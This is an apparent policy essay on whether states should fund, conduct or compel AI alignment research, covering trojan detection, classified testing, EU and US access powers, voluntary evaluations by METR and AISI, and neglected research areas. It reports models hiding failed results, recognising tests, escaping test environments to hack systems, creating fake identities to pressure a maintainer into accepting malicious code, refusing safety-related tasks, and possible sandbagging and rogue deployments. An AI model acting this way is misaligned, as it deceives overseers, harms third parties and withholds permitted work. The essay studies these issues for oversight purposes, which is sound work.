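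This is the best argument that alignment research needs secrets, and also that governments can't share them. If an intelligence agency told a lab which triggers to look for, someone there could leak the list, and the hostile state might then work out who had betrayed it. But such a tip would mostly help with checking particular models. It would contribute less to a general method for finding trojans, which has to work on attacks nobody has warned about.

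Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) could connect intelligence with this kind of research. The government launched it in November 2024 with £8.2 million from its Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, among its partners, along with AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* describes its work on the security of AI supply chains, agents and infrastructure. Much of this work concerns protecting AI systems from attackers, and it overlaps with alignment mainly in research on tampered models.

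LASR's open work so far shows little sign of drawing on secret knowledge. It funded *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC. The two held a workshop and surveyed 18 participants from 13 organisations, 78% of whom said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The report's examples of attacks come from the press and other public sources, and it treats alignment as a separate discussion. GCHQ may be passing intelligence to LASR's researchers privately, but if so, outsiders can't judge how much it helps.

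### Military and intelligence uses

According to a note alongside CSET's *Anthropic Thinks Its Own Success Is Key to Making AI Safe* (2026), the Pentagon has made agreements with seven major technology companies to put AI into classified military systems. The details of these systems are secret, including what the models read, which tools they can use and who checks their work. These details matter for alignment because a model may behave well in one setting and badly in another. They matter more now that models often recognise tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in most of AISI's runs. Someone who could copy a working intelligence system, including its files and staff messages, could build a more convincing test than anyone who had to guess what the system looks like.

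Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) argues that the US government should test national security models for scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend while hiding its aims or abilities. A scheming model could misrepresent facts to intelligence officers, leak confidential military data or blackmail officials to avoid being shut down. The paper recommends testing for attempts to disable oversight, copy out weights, underperform on purpose and lie, among other things. It also recommends testing the controls around the model, because failing to find scheming doesn't prove there is none.

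Under Apollo's plan, officials would decide what results they expect before testing the model in controlled environments. They would then repeat the tests in realistic environments, starting with low stakes and unclassified information, and return the model to the controlled environment if it did anything worrying. While the guidance is being drafted, departments could write acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes.

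Apollo designs tests like these, so it would gain if governments wanted more of them, but the argument for testing is still strong, given the harm a dishonest model could do in an intelligence agency. The same argument gives less support to secret research. Testers would do most of their learning about what scheming looks like and which tests expose it before anyone used classified information, and they would need the real system only for the last stage.

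That last stage is also evaluation until someone uses the failures to improve the model, which usually only the lab can do. The testers would have to tell the lab about the failures, though perhaps not in much detail. If a model hid a failed search from an analyst, the lab would need to know that the model hides failed searches when a deadline is close, but not what the analyst was searching for. Testers could write up many failures this way, much as the NNSA wrote its list for Anthropic, provided the lab and the government were on good terms, which Anthropic and the Pentagon currently are not.

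The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has sponsored alignment research on a military use, largely in the open. Its In the Moment programme deals with triage, in which medics with too many casualties decide whom to treat first, often without a right answer. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, says the programme aims to build algorithms that share the decision-making attributes of trusted humans, and to score how closely an algorithm and a person match. The score is meant to predict whether the person is willing to leave decisions to the algorithm. DARPA contracted Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure human attributes, and Kitware and Parallax to build the algorithms (DARPA, 2023).

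*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports an experiment with 64 military medical staff. The researchers first measured how each person made decisions, including how far they favoured casualties from their own unit and how much weight they gave to a casualty's responsibility for the situation. Participants then saw decisions by an AI that matched their profile, one that didn't, and an unadjusted baseline, and rated their trust in each. When they had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

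Matching had a real but small effect on trust. The correlation was about 0.22, which means that matching accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. People may also trust an AI that shares their faults. A medic who unfairly favours friends will presumably be comfortable with an AI that does the same. The programme is alignment research in that it tries to make an AI act as a particular user would, but it doesn't address whether a model might be hiding its real aims.

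The American programme In the Moment appears to have needed no classified information. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says that the company's algorithms are open source and that it and its university partners have produced 60 publications from the programme. The armed forces supplied medics willing to take part, in Britain as well as America. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the British defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, describes trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025, in which participants decided whether to delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl had announced no results by March 2026. The American programme has moved on to cyber security, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026).

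### Sharing secrets with outside researchers

Civil servants don't have to do the research, even when it requires classified information. Private contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories. TrojAI's testers included staff from one of these laboratories, Sandia, and from research centres at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities that do a lot of defence work. A government that wanted classified alignment research could hire organisations like these, or give security clearances to some researchers at AI labs.

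Thurnherr and colleagues note that some people in private industry can get clearance, but that developing evaluations on a large scale with classified material is difficult there, and in some areas impossible with the most sensitive material. Requiring clearance also shrinks an already small pool of researchers, because the United States generally clears only its own citizens and many of the AI researchers who work there are from other countries.

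Location is a further problem for alignment research, because classified information is kept in government facilities, while the weights of the leading models and most of the computing power are in the labs' data centres. Anthropic and the NNSA showed that a finished model can be run on a classified network. But training several altered versions of a leading model there would require a large classified data centre and a lab willing to send its weights and training methods. Classified research will therefore probably be limited to smaller models or to experiments that don't change the weights.

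These difficulties can seem more common than they are. One way to check whether they apply is to ask if researchers could replace the secret with an invented one. The TrojAI teams could use invented trojans, because a detector that finds one has a fair chance of finding a real trojan of the same type. Anthropic needed real nuclear warning signs, because its classifier has to recognise actual weapons work. Misuse prevention often depends on the secret's content, whereas alignment research more often depends on how the model behaves around the secret, so an invented one is usually enough. The exceptions are cases where a model might detect the difference, such as the last stage of Apollo's plan.

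### Secret discoveries in cryptography

Cryptography is the best-documented case of states doing research in secret while companies and universities worked on the same problems. The secret researchers were sometimes years ahead.

| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of encryption without a shared secret key | James Ellis, GCHQ, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
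| A practical public-key cipher | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman (RSA), April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM by 1974, the NSA earlier | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years |

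Public-key cryptography allows people who have never met to send each other secret messages. Before it, they first had to share a key by a safe route, such as a courier. GCHQ's mathematicians found a way to avoid this step but kept the method secret until December 1997. By then, the methods of Diffie, Hellman and the RSA team were protecting payments on the internet.

The public gained essentially nothing from GCHQ's lead, because it would have had public-key cryptography on the same date if Ellis, Cocks and Williamson had never worked on it. GCHQ does not seem to have made much practical use of the discovery in the 1970s either. In *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, which he wrote in 1987 and GCHQ released ten years later, Ellis explained that cryptographers normally work in closed communities because their work is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. That may be right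 for codes, but an alignment method is most valuable when every lab uses it, including foreign ones.

Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by making small changes to the input and studying how the output changes. IBM's engineers discovered it while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, and they chose the cipher's internal tables to resist it. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

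Everyone who used DES had protection against differential cryptanalysis, an attack they had never heard of. Something similar could happen in AI if a government told a lab about a way of tampering with models and the lab trained its next model to resist it, without explaining why. But only companies that know about an attack can deliberately defend against it in this way. For example, engineers at the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir later used differential cryptanalysis to break several versions of it. Companies don't always need a government to tell them about an attack, though. The NSA already knew about differential cryptanalysis, but IBM's mathematicians discovered it themselves.

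Secrecy also led some outside experts to distrust DES. They could see the tables but not the reasons for them, and for years they suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. The tables turned out to be sound, but the suspicion had some basis, because the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a short key was enough. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in under three days by trying keys one after another.

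A secret alignment method would meet the same distrust, probably with better reason. Mathematicians eventually had strong evidence that the DES tables were good. Nobody has a comparable way to show that a model is aligned, and methods that seem to work often fail when someone changes the test, as TrojAI's detectors did after earning perfect scores. The testers found the weakness because they had spare models and time to try them. If the detectors had been classified, fewer people would have looked, and an agency might have relied on the perfect scores.

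### Secret methods and secret facts

GCHQ lost its lead in public-key cryptography within seven years because other people had the same ideas. Anyone with enough skill and computing power might likewise find a general method for aligning models. A government that discovered one in secret could not count on a long lead, particularly if AI helps others search faster.

Facts about the world are different, because a lab can't work out by reasoning alone which training data a hostile state has tampered with, or how an intelligence agency has set up its model. If secrets give governments a lasting advantage in alignment research, it is more likely to come from facts like these. More of the research that draws on them can also be published. An agency that learned of a new kind of trojan could describe an invented one with the same general features and pay outside researchers to find a way to detect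 it. Anyone could then test the detector, and the agency could try it privately on the real trojan. The agency would need enough technical staff to write a good imitation and run the final check, which is much less work than doing all the research.

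## Research that needs legal powers to obtain models and records

Most of what alignment researchers want to know about the leading models is a commercial secret rather than a state secret. Labs know how they trained each model, what went wrong during training, and what their unreleased models do inside the company. Only a government can pass a law requiring labs to give it this information. That power is useful only if a lab would otherwise withhold the information, or share it late or selectively.

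### Five studies that could need compulsion

| Study | What researchers would need |
|---|---|
| Comparing alignment across labs under one protocol | Equivalent versions of each lab's model, with the same tools, computing budget and view of the chain of thought |
| Tracing when a bad tendency arises in training | Copies of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards used, and computing power to repeat parts of the run |
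| Analysing incidents across companies | Reports in a common format, logs, near misses, and figures for how much each company uses its agents |
| Recovering unpublished negative results | A list of the alignment experiments each lab began, including abandoned ones, with results |
| Studying models used only inside labs | The unreleased models, their permissions, and records of what they did and what the lab's monitoring caught |

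Anyone can compare public models by paying to use them, but small differences in method can make the comparison unreliable. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which changing the wording or structure of a test substantially changed the results. A single tester would need the same access from every lab, including to the full chain of thought, which several labs show customers only as a summary. Labs that expect to rank last have the least reason to grant that access.

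To find out when a bad tendency arose, researchers need copies of the model from different stages of training. Suppose a finished model lies to reviewers about failed tests. Researchers with weekly copies could test each one, find that the lying began in week six, and look up which tasks the lab added that week. They could then resume training from the week-five copy without those tasks to see whether the lying still appeared. Labs have sometimes shared saved copies with outside partners. But the copies take up a lot of storage, and once a lab has deleted one, researchers can't get it back through legal powers.

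Incident counts mean little on their own. Suppose one company reports 20 incidents in 10 million hours of agents' work, and another reports 5 in 1 million hours. The second company has fewer incidents but a higher reported rate, 5 per million hours compared with 2. If its monitoring catches only a quarter of incidents while the first company's catches four-fifths, the true rates are 20 and 2.5 per million hours. Researchers therefore need to know how much each company uses its agents and how well it monitors them, and companies rarely publish either.

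Negative results matter because researchers who see only successes will overrate their methods. If twenty teams test a worthless training method, and each has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one team gets one. If the other teams don't publish their results, the method looks promising. A lab has little reason to publish a failure, especially if doing so might save a competitor money.

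Models that labs use only internally are the hardest to study from outside, because the public may not know they exist. They are also the most relevant to the concern AISI's directors raised with the prime minister, because labs use them to build the next models.

### The EU's powers

The European Commission has the strongest powers of this kind. It has been able to use them to enforce the AI Act, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documents that companies must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access through the company's API or other technical means, including source code.

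The AI Office can use Article 92 only after consulting a board of member states' representatives, and only on one of two grounds. Either the documents don't show whether the company complied, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. A systemic-risk investigation would most likely follow an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

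A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Paskov and colleagues note that evaluation results could also lead the AI Office to request safety measures or remove a model from the market.

These powers exist to enforce the law and are poorly suited to general research. Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets, and must delete the data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A team that wanted five labs' training records to study how deception arises in AI models in general would probably not qualify. The AI Office also could not keep records from an old investigation in case they proved useful.

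There are two partial ways around this. Loss of control over AI is one of the systemic risks in the code of practice that accompanies the Act, so investigating why several labs' agents evade monitoring could be both legitimate enforcement and good alignment research. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its own tasks, which, as Paskov and colleagues point out, include developing tools and methods for evaluating models. Research on how to test models therefore has a legal route to company data, but research on how to train them better does not, unless it comes out of an investigation.

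Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in research. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems, the Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Article 2 supports their reading, since it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their most capable models, as well as from their sale and use.

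The Commission's case looks fairly good when a company already sells a closely related model in Europe, but much weaker for a model that the company keeps to itself. The Act's preamble suggests that the rules do not apply to a model used only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The EU's powers are therefore least certain for internal models, which are also the hardest for outsiders to study. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Those investigations may settle part of the question.

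### American reporting duties and proposed laws

The US government tests models by agreement with the companies. It finalised a voluntary framework for this in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. On 9 October the president's AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The task force's announcement is not a statute, and companies may not know what happens if they don't comply.

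Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

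These duties will give researchers less information than they might hope. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Most near misses fall outside the definition of a reportable incident. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a lab that builds an equally capable model with less computing power could be exempt.

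Members of Congress have proposed going much further, though none of their proposals was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require approval before an advanced model's release. Another, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

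The SAFE AI Act would do the most for alignment research. An approval process lets officials examine a model when it is nearly finished, but by then the lab may have deleted earlier copies. Evaluators working inside the company could watch a tendency develop and ask the lab to keep the relevant copies. However, most of the draft bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it would still need to let evaluators do research as well as check compliance.

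### What labs have shared voluntarily

Labs have already given outsiders considerable access without any of these laws. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026).

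Anthropic went further by letting METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. To find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, they interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The project studied the pace of development rather than alignment, but it is the fullest test so far of how much a lab will voluntarily show outsiders.

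METR measured progress with a composite of many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR combined these figures with evidence from inside Anthropic and estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

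METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes, however, that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without help from AI. Both numbers are uncertain. Most of the benchmarks have clear right answers, and progress on them may not carry over to open-ended work.

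Access also let METR check Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

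Because of the redactions that Liam Byrne raised with the prime minister, the public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the purpose of the arrangement is for evaluators to see what the public can't, then share their evidence and conclusions.

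A legal power could have given a second group of experts the right to examine the redacted evidence and say whether they agreed with METR. This would have been quite valuable, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A regulator would still not have published the evidence, because it would have to protect trade secrets too.

Legal powers would have made a clearer difference to METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check partway through the project. Knowing this split would help governments estimate how much alignment research a lab will do without them. METR could report that the check had been dropped, but it could not require Anthropic to reinstate it.

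AISI has also learned a lot from tests that developers agreed to voluntarily. Anthropic gave it a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release, and AISI tested the model as a coding assistant in a simulated AI lab, looking for attempts to sabotage safety research. AISI found no confirmed sabotage, but the model often refused to help with safety-related tasks. AISI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers likewise came from tests that OpenAI had no legal duty to allow.

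AISI reported an "unsanctioned incident" during cyber testing in August 2026, in which Anthropic and OpenAI models showed "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviours, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). In what may be part of the same episode, Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during an AISI test and used them to press a real software maintainer on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to approve malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

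AISI ran the test involved in the August incident, so it could presumably study the logs and publish an account without asking for more data. But to learn why the models behaved as they did, it would also need the training records, which only the companies have.

### Where voluntary access fails

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The two companies had released several other new models two days before the report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the news as AISI's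 second blow that month.

The administration reversed its request, and AISI regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. A gap that long does little harm to a year-long study, but it matters more for tests that have to happen before a release. AISI also can't easily plan long projects around access that a foreign government might interrupt again.

A British law would not have solved the problem. Parliament could have required pre-release testing of any model sold in Britain, but the companies would have had to choose between a British statute and a request from the White House, and might have kept the models out of Britain. The European Commission's powers have a similar limit. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, so the Commission might have struggled to show that the model was on the European market.

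The United States is in a much better position, because most of the leading labs are there. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the Trump administration was already dictating in July which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If it can do that, it could presumably also require labs to admit researchers, but so far it has used its influence mainly to keep people out.

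Voluntary access also leaves out companies that don't want to take part. METR's study of internal models included only four companies, none of them xAI or a Chinese developer. This doesn't prove that anyone refused. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR offered companies a "silent exit option" because its work depends on good relations with them, so outsiders can't tell whether another company joined and then left. If the companies with the worst results are the most likely to stay away, a study of volunteers will make the industry look safer than it is.

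*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that even the participating companies are under no real check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR is understaffed, and that its people have close social ties to the labs. METR has acknowledged the ties and says it shares a research centre with some lab employees.

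The comparison with bank supervisors does make METR's position look stronger than it is, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But Gyges underrates the criticism METR has been able to publish. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Criticism evidently doesn't have to end such a relationship, although METR says that objecting to redactions could affect its future access to companies.

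Voluntary evaluators also have trouble checking whether a developer has fixed the problems they found. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this. An inspector with a legal right of entry could return to check the fixes.

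### Legal powers and trusted recipients

For some of the five studies, labs may worry less about sharing information than about who receives it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that labs report safety information to governments, to independent experts and to each other. A government body that receives it should be able to keep it secure, understand it and act on it impartially. Details of training would go only to governments. Information about risks and remedies would also go to the experts and to those labs that contribute reports of their own.

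This rule of reciprocity suits negative results. A lab that learns which alignment methods have failed elsewhere can avoid wasting months on them, so it has a reason to share its own failures. Forcing labs to hand over negative results would work poorly, because officials can't easily demand the results of an experiment they have never heard of, and a lab can abandon a project without writing it up. A government could instead require labs to register major alignment experiments before they start. American law has required something similar for many clinical trials since 2007. Registration makes missing results visible, though companies and universities have not always reported on time. The harder part would be deciding what counts as an experiment, because researchers, and now AI agents, try many small ideas every day.

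Incident research needs both a legal duty to report and a recipient that people trust with their reports. Companies have strong reasons to hide serious incidents, so a duty to report them is the only way to get a reasonably complete count. But outsiders may never learn of near misses, and people are more likely to report those if they don't expect punishment. American aviation has long combined the two approaches. Airlines must carry flight recorders and report accidents, while pilots can send confidential accounts of their mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report accidental violations. An AI institute that wanted frank reports of near misses should probably not be the body that issues fines.

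Compulsion could reduce candour in other studies too. METR's evaluators relied on researchers who could explain what the internal numbers meant. If a regulator had demanded the same files, the company's lawyers might have sent them with little explanation, and the evaluators could easily have misread them. This is a serious problem for research on how a tendency arises in training, where the important clue may be an engineer's memory that something looked odd in week six. An engineer legally required to answer questions could still leave that out if nobody asked about it.

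Companies might also record less if they expected officials to read everything. They would have to keep most training data and logs, because their engineers need them to build the models. But they might drop records they can do without, such as candid write-ups of incidents and old saved copies of models. A narrow duty to preserve these would help more than a broad right to demand whatever exists. For example, a law could require labs to save copies of the model at set points in each large training run and keep them for two years. Outside researchers could then negotiate access before the copies were deleted.

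Researchers can compare different labs' public models with little legal compulsion, but comparing unreleased models takes more, because one refusal leaves a gap and several make the comparison misleading. A legal power could require every company to take part under the same conditions. Regulators might rarely need to use it, since labs are more likely to agree to a reasonable request if they know a regulator can insist.

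The case for legally compelling access is strongest for models used only inside labs. Outsiders can't test these models through a released product, the company alone decides when anyone may examine them, and a lab that had found something alarming might be tempted to wait. METR has shown that labs will sometimes give outsiders access, but not that they would do so after such a finding. National borders also matter most for these models. A country can set conditions for selling a model to its citizens, but a model that never leaves a company in California is largely out of reach of governments outside the United States.

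### Opening access to outside researchers

A state can use its legal powers to get access for outside researchers instead of doing the research itself. The EU already does something like this with social media. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, regulators can require very large online platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

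The AI Act has no equivalent. The Commission may appoint independent experts under Article 92, but they carry out evaluations on its behalf and can't choose their own questions. People outside government could clearly do this work, though. METR, for example, already gives technical assistance to the AI Office.

An AI law modelled on Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would have to give researchers access in a different way, because no lab should hand a university the weights of its best model. Researchers could work on the lab's premises, as METR did at Anthropic, or write experiments for the lab's engineers to run on its own computers. Tracing how a tendency develops during training could also take a lot of computing power, and the law would have to specify who pays for it.

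The government would still need its own technical staff to judge which proposals deserve access, whether a lab's objection about trade secrets is genuine, and whether a file that the lab can't find is likely to exist. This would take a few dozen experienced people, and AISI already employs people who could do it.

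## Questions of public interest that labs and universities neglect

The argument from neglect is that the state should study certain questions because nobody else will. It doesn't depend on secret information or legal powers, which only governments have. Anyone with enough money and skilled staff could study, for example, whether people who use an AI assistant every day gradually come to want different things.

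Predictions that a question will stay neglected are easy to get wrong. In 2022 hardly anyone studied how AI agents behave when they work unsupervised for a day, because no agent could do so. Labs and universities took up the question once such agents existed, so a government that had set up a ten-year programme on it would have been working alongside many others. Structural neglect, by contrast, lasts because nobody outside government has a reason to do the work.

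### Why some gaps last

The most obvious reason a question stays neglected is that nobody can make money from the answer. A lab will pay to find out whether a training method works on its next model, but it gains little by repeating a rival's experiment to check the result. Universities don't reward replication much either, since journals prefer new results.

Other results would embarrass whoever paid for them. Suppose a lab suspects that its chatbot keeps users talking by flattering them. If it investigates and confirms this, it has to either make the product less popular or ignore evidence that a court may later see. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company demonstrably knew how its products might be unsafe. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to advise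 the lab not to investigate.

The harm from a failure sometimes falls on outsiders. When AI agents from several companies interact, each company can blame the others if something goes wrong. Delaney and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs reacted to one another and the stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars. A company that funded research on preventing such failures would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with the rest of the market.

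Finally, some studies are too long or too large for an ordinary grant. To find out whether an assistant changes people's goals, researchers might have to follow several thousand users for five years. Most doctoral students need to finish sooner, and the lab that built the assistant would have replaced the model many times before the results came in.

None of these reasons would stop a patient foundation from funding the work. The neglect is therefore structural only if labs, universities and donors each have a reason to stay away. People who argue for public research often explain only why labs do. The European think tank CFG, for example, argues in *We have no science of safe AI* that policymakers must take a proactive role because industry is unlikely to prioritise the subject on its own.

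### Three attempts to measure neglect

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) counted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse and that either appeared on a company's website or had a first author from the company. They compared these papers with a list of eleven approaches to safety and found that 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training. Another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

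Labs don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They picked out three approaches that had few papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

- Model organisms of misalignment (one paper) are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, so that they can study it and test remedies, much as biologists use mice.
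- Multi-agent safety (no papers) deals with what can go wrong when AI systems interact.
- Safety by design (two papers) looks for kinds of AI that would be safe for theoretical reasons, such as systems that come with a mathematical proof that the risk is below some level.

When Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on the forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind replied that it left out about half of his company's interpretability work from the period. A co-author explained that the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. Stein-Perlman called paper-counting "crude" because it ignores the papers' quality. With only 80 papers in the sample, a few omissions can also greatly change the results for a small category.

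*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It used keywords and an AI model to pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. It also searched for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and other areas where AI products could do serious harm. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. One category covered flattery, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. It contained 6 company papers and 16 university papers, adjusted for papers with authors from several institutions.

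The percentages are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with harm, so low figures are unsurprising. The keywords also matched many papers that aren't about safety (only 26% of the medical ones were) and missed safety papers that use other words. A study of how chatbots manipulate people would not have matched unless its title or abstract also contained a word such as "persuasive". The size of the dataset is slightly unclear too, because the paper's breakdown by type of institution adds up to 8,261 papers.

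Academics are free to study topics that companies would rather avoid, but they studied them hardly more often than the companies did. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of data, because the companies keep the records of how people use their products. They mainly recommend giving outside researchers access to these records, which would require legal powers or the companies' consent rather than government laboratories. They also found that the companies' safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. The study is therefore good evidence that labs neglect what happens to people who use their products, but not that they neglect alignment.

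In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate the importance and tractability of research areas from a list of 105, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. *Expert Survey* multiplies the two average ratings to score how promising each area is.

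Forecasting which new abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 out of 25, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Monitoring AI agents came fourth, with nine raters and a score of 19.7. All the areas within multi-agent interactions ranked in the top 30, which lends some support to the 2024 list. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional and acknowledge that respondents may have favoured their own fields.

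The survey didn't ask how neglected each area is, so two areas could both score 18 even if one had 300 researchers and the other had four. To find out where public money would add most, it would have needed to ask how many people will be working on each area in two or three years if the government does nothing. O'Brien and colleagues discuss this for a few areas. For example, a company may want its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities in order to meet regulatory standards, so it has less reason to look for hidden abilities. They add that Anthropic has nevertheless done some of that work.

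### What became of the 2024 list

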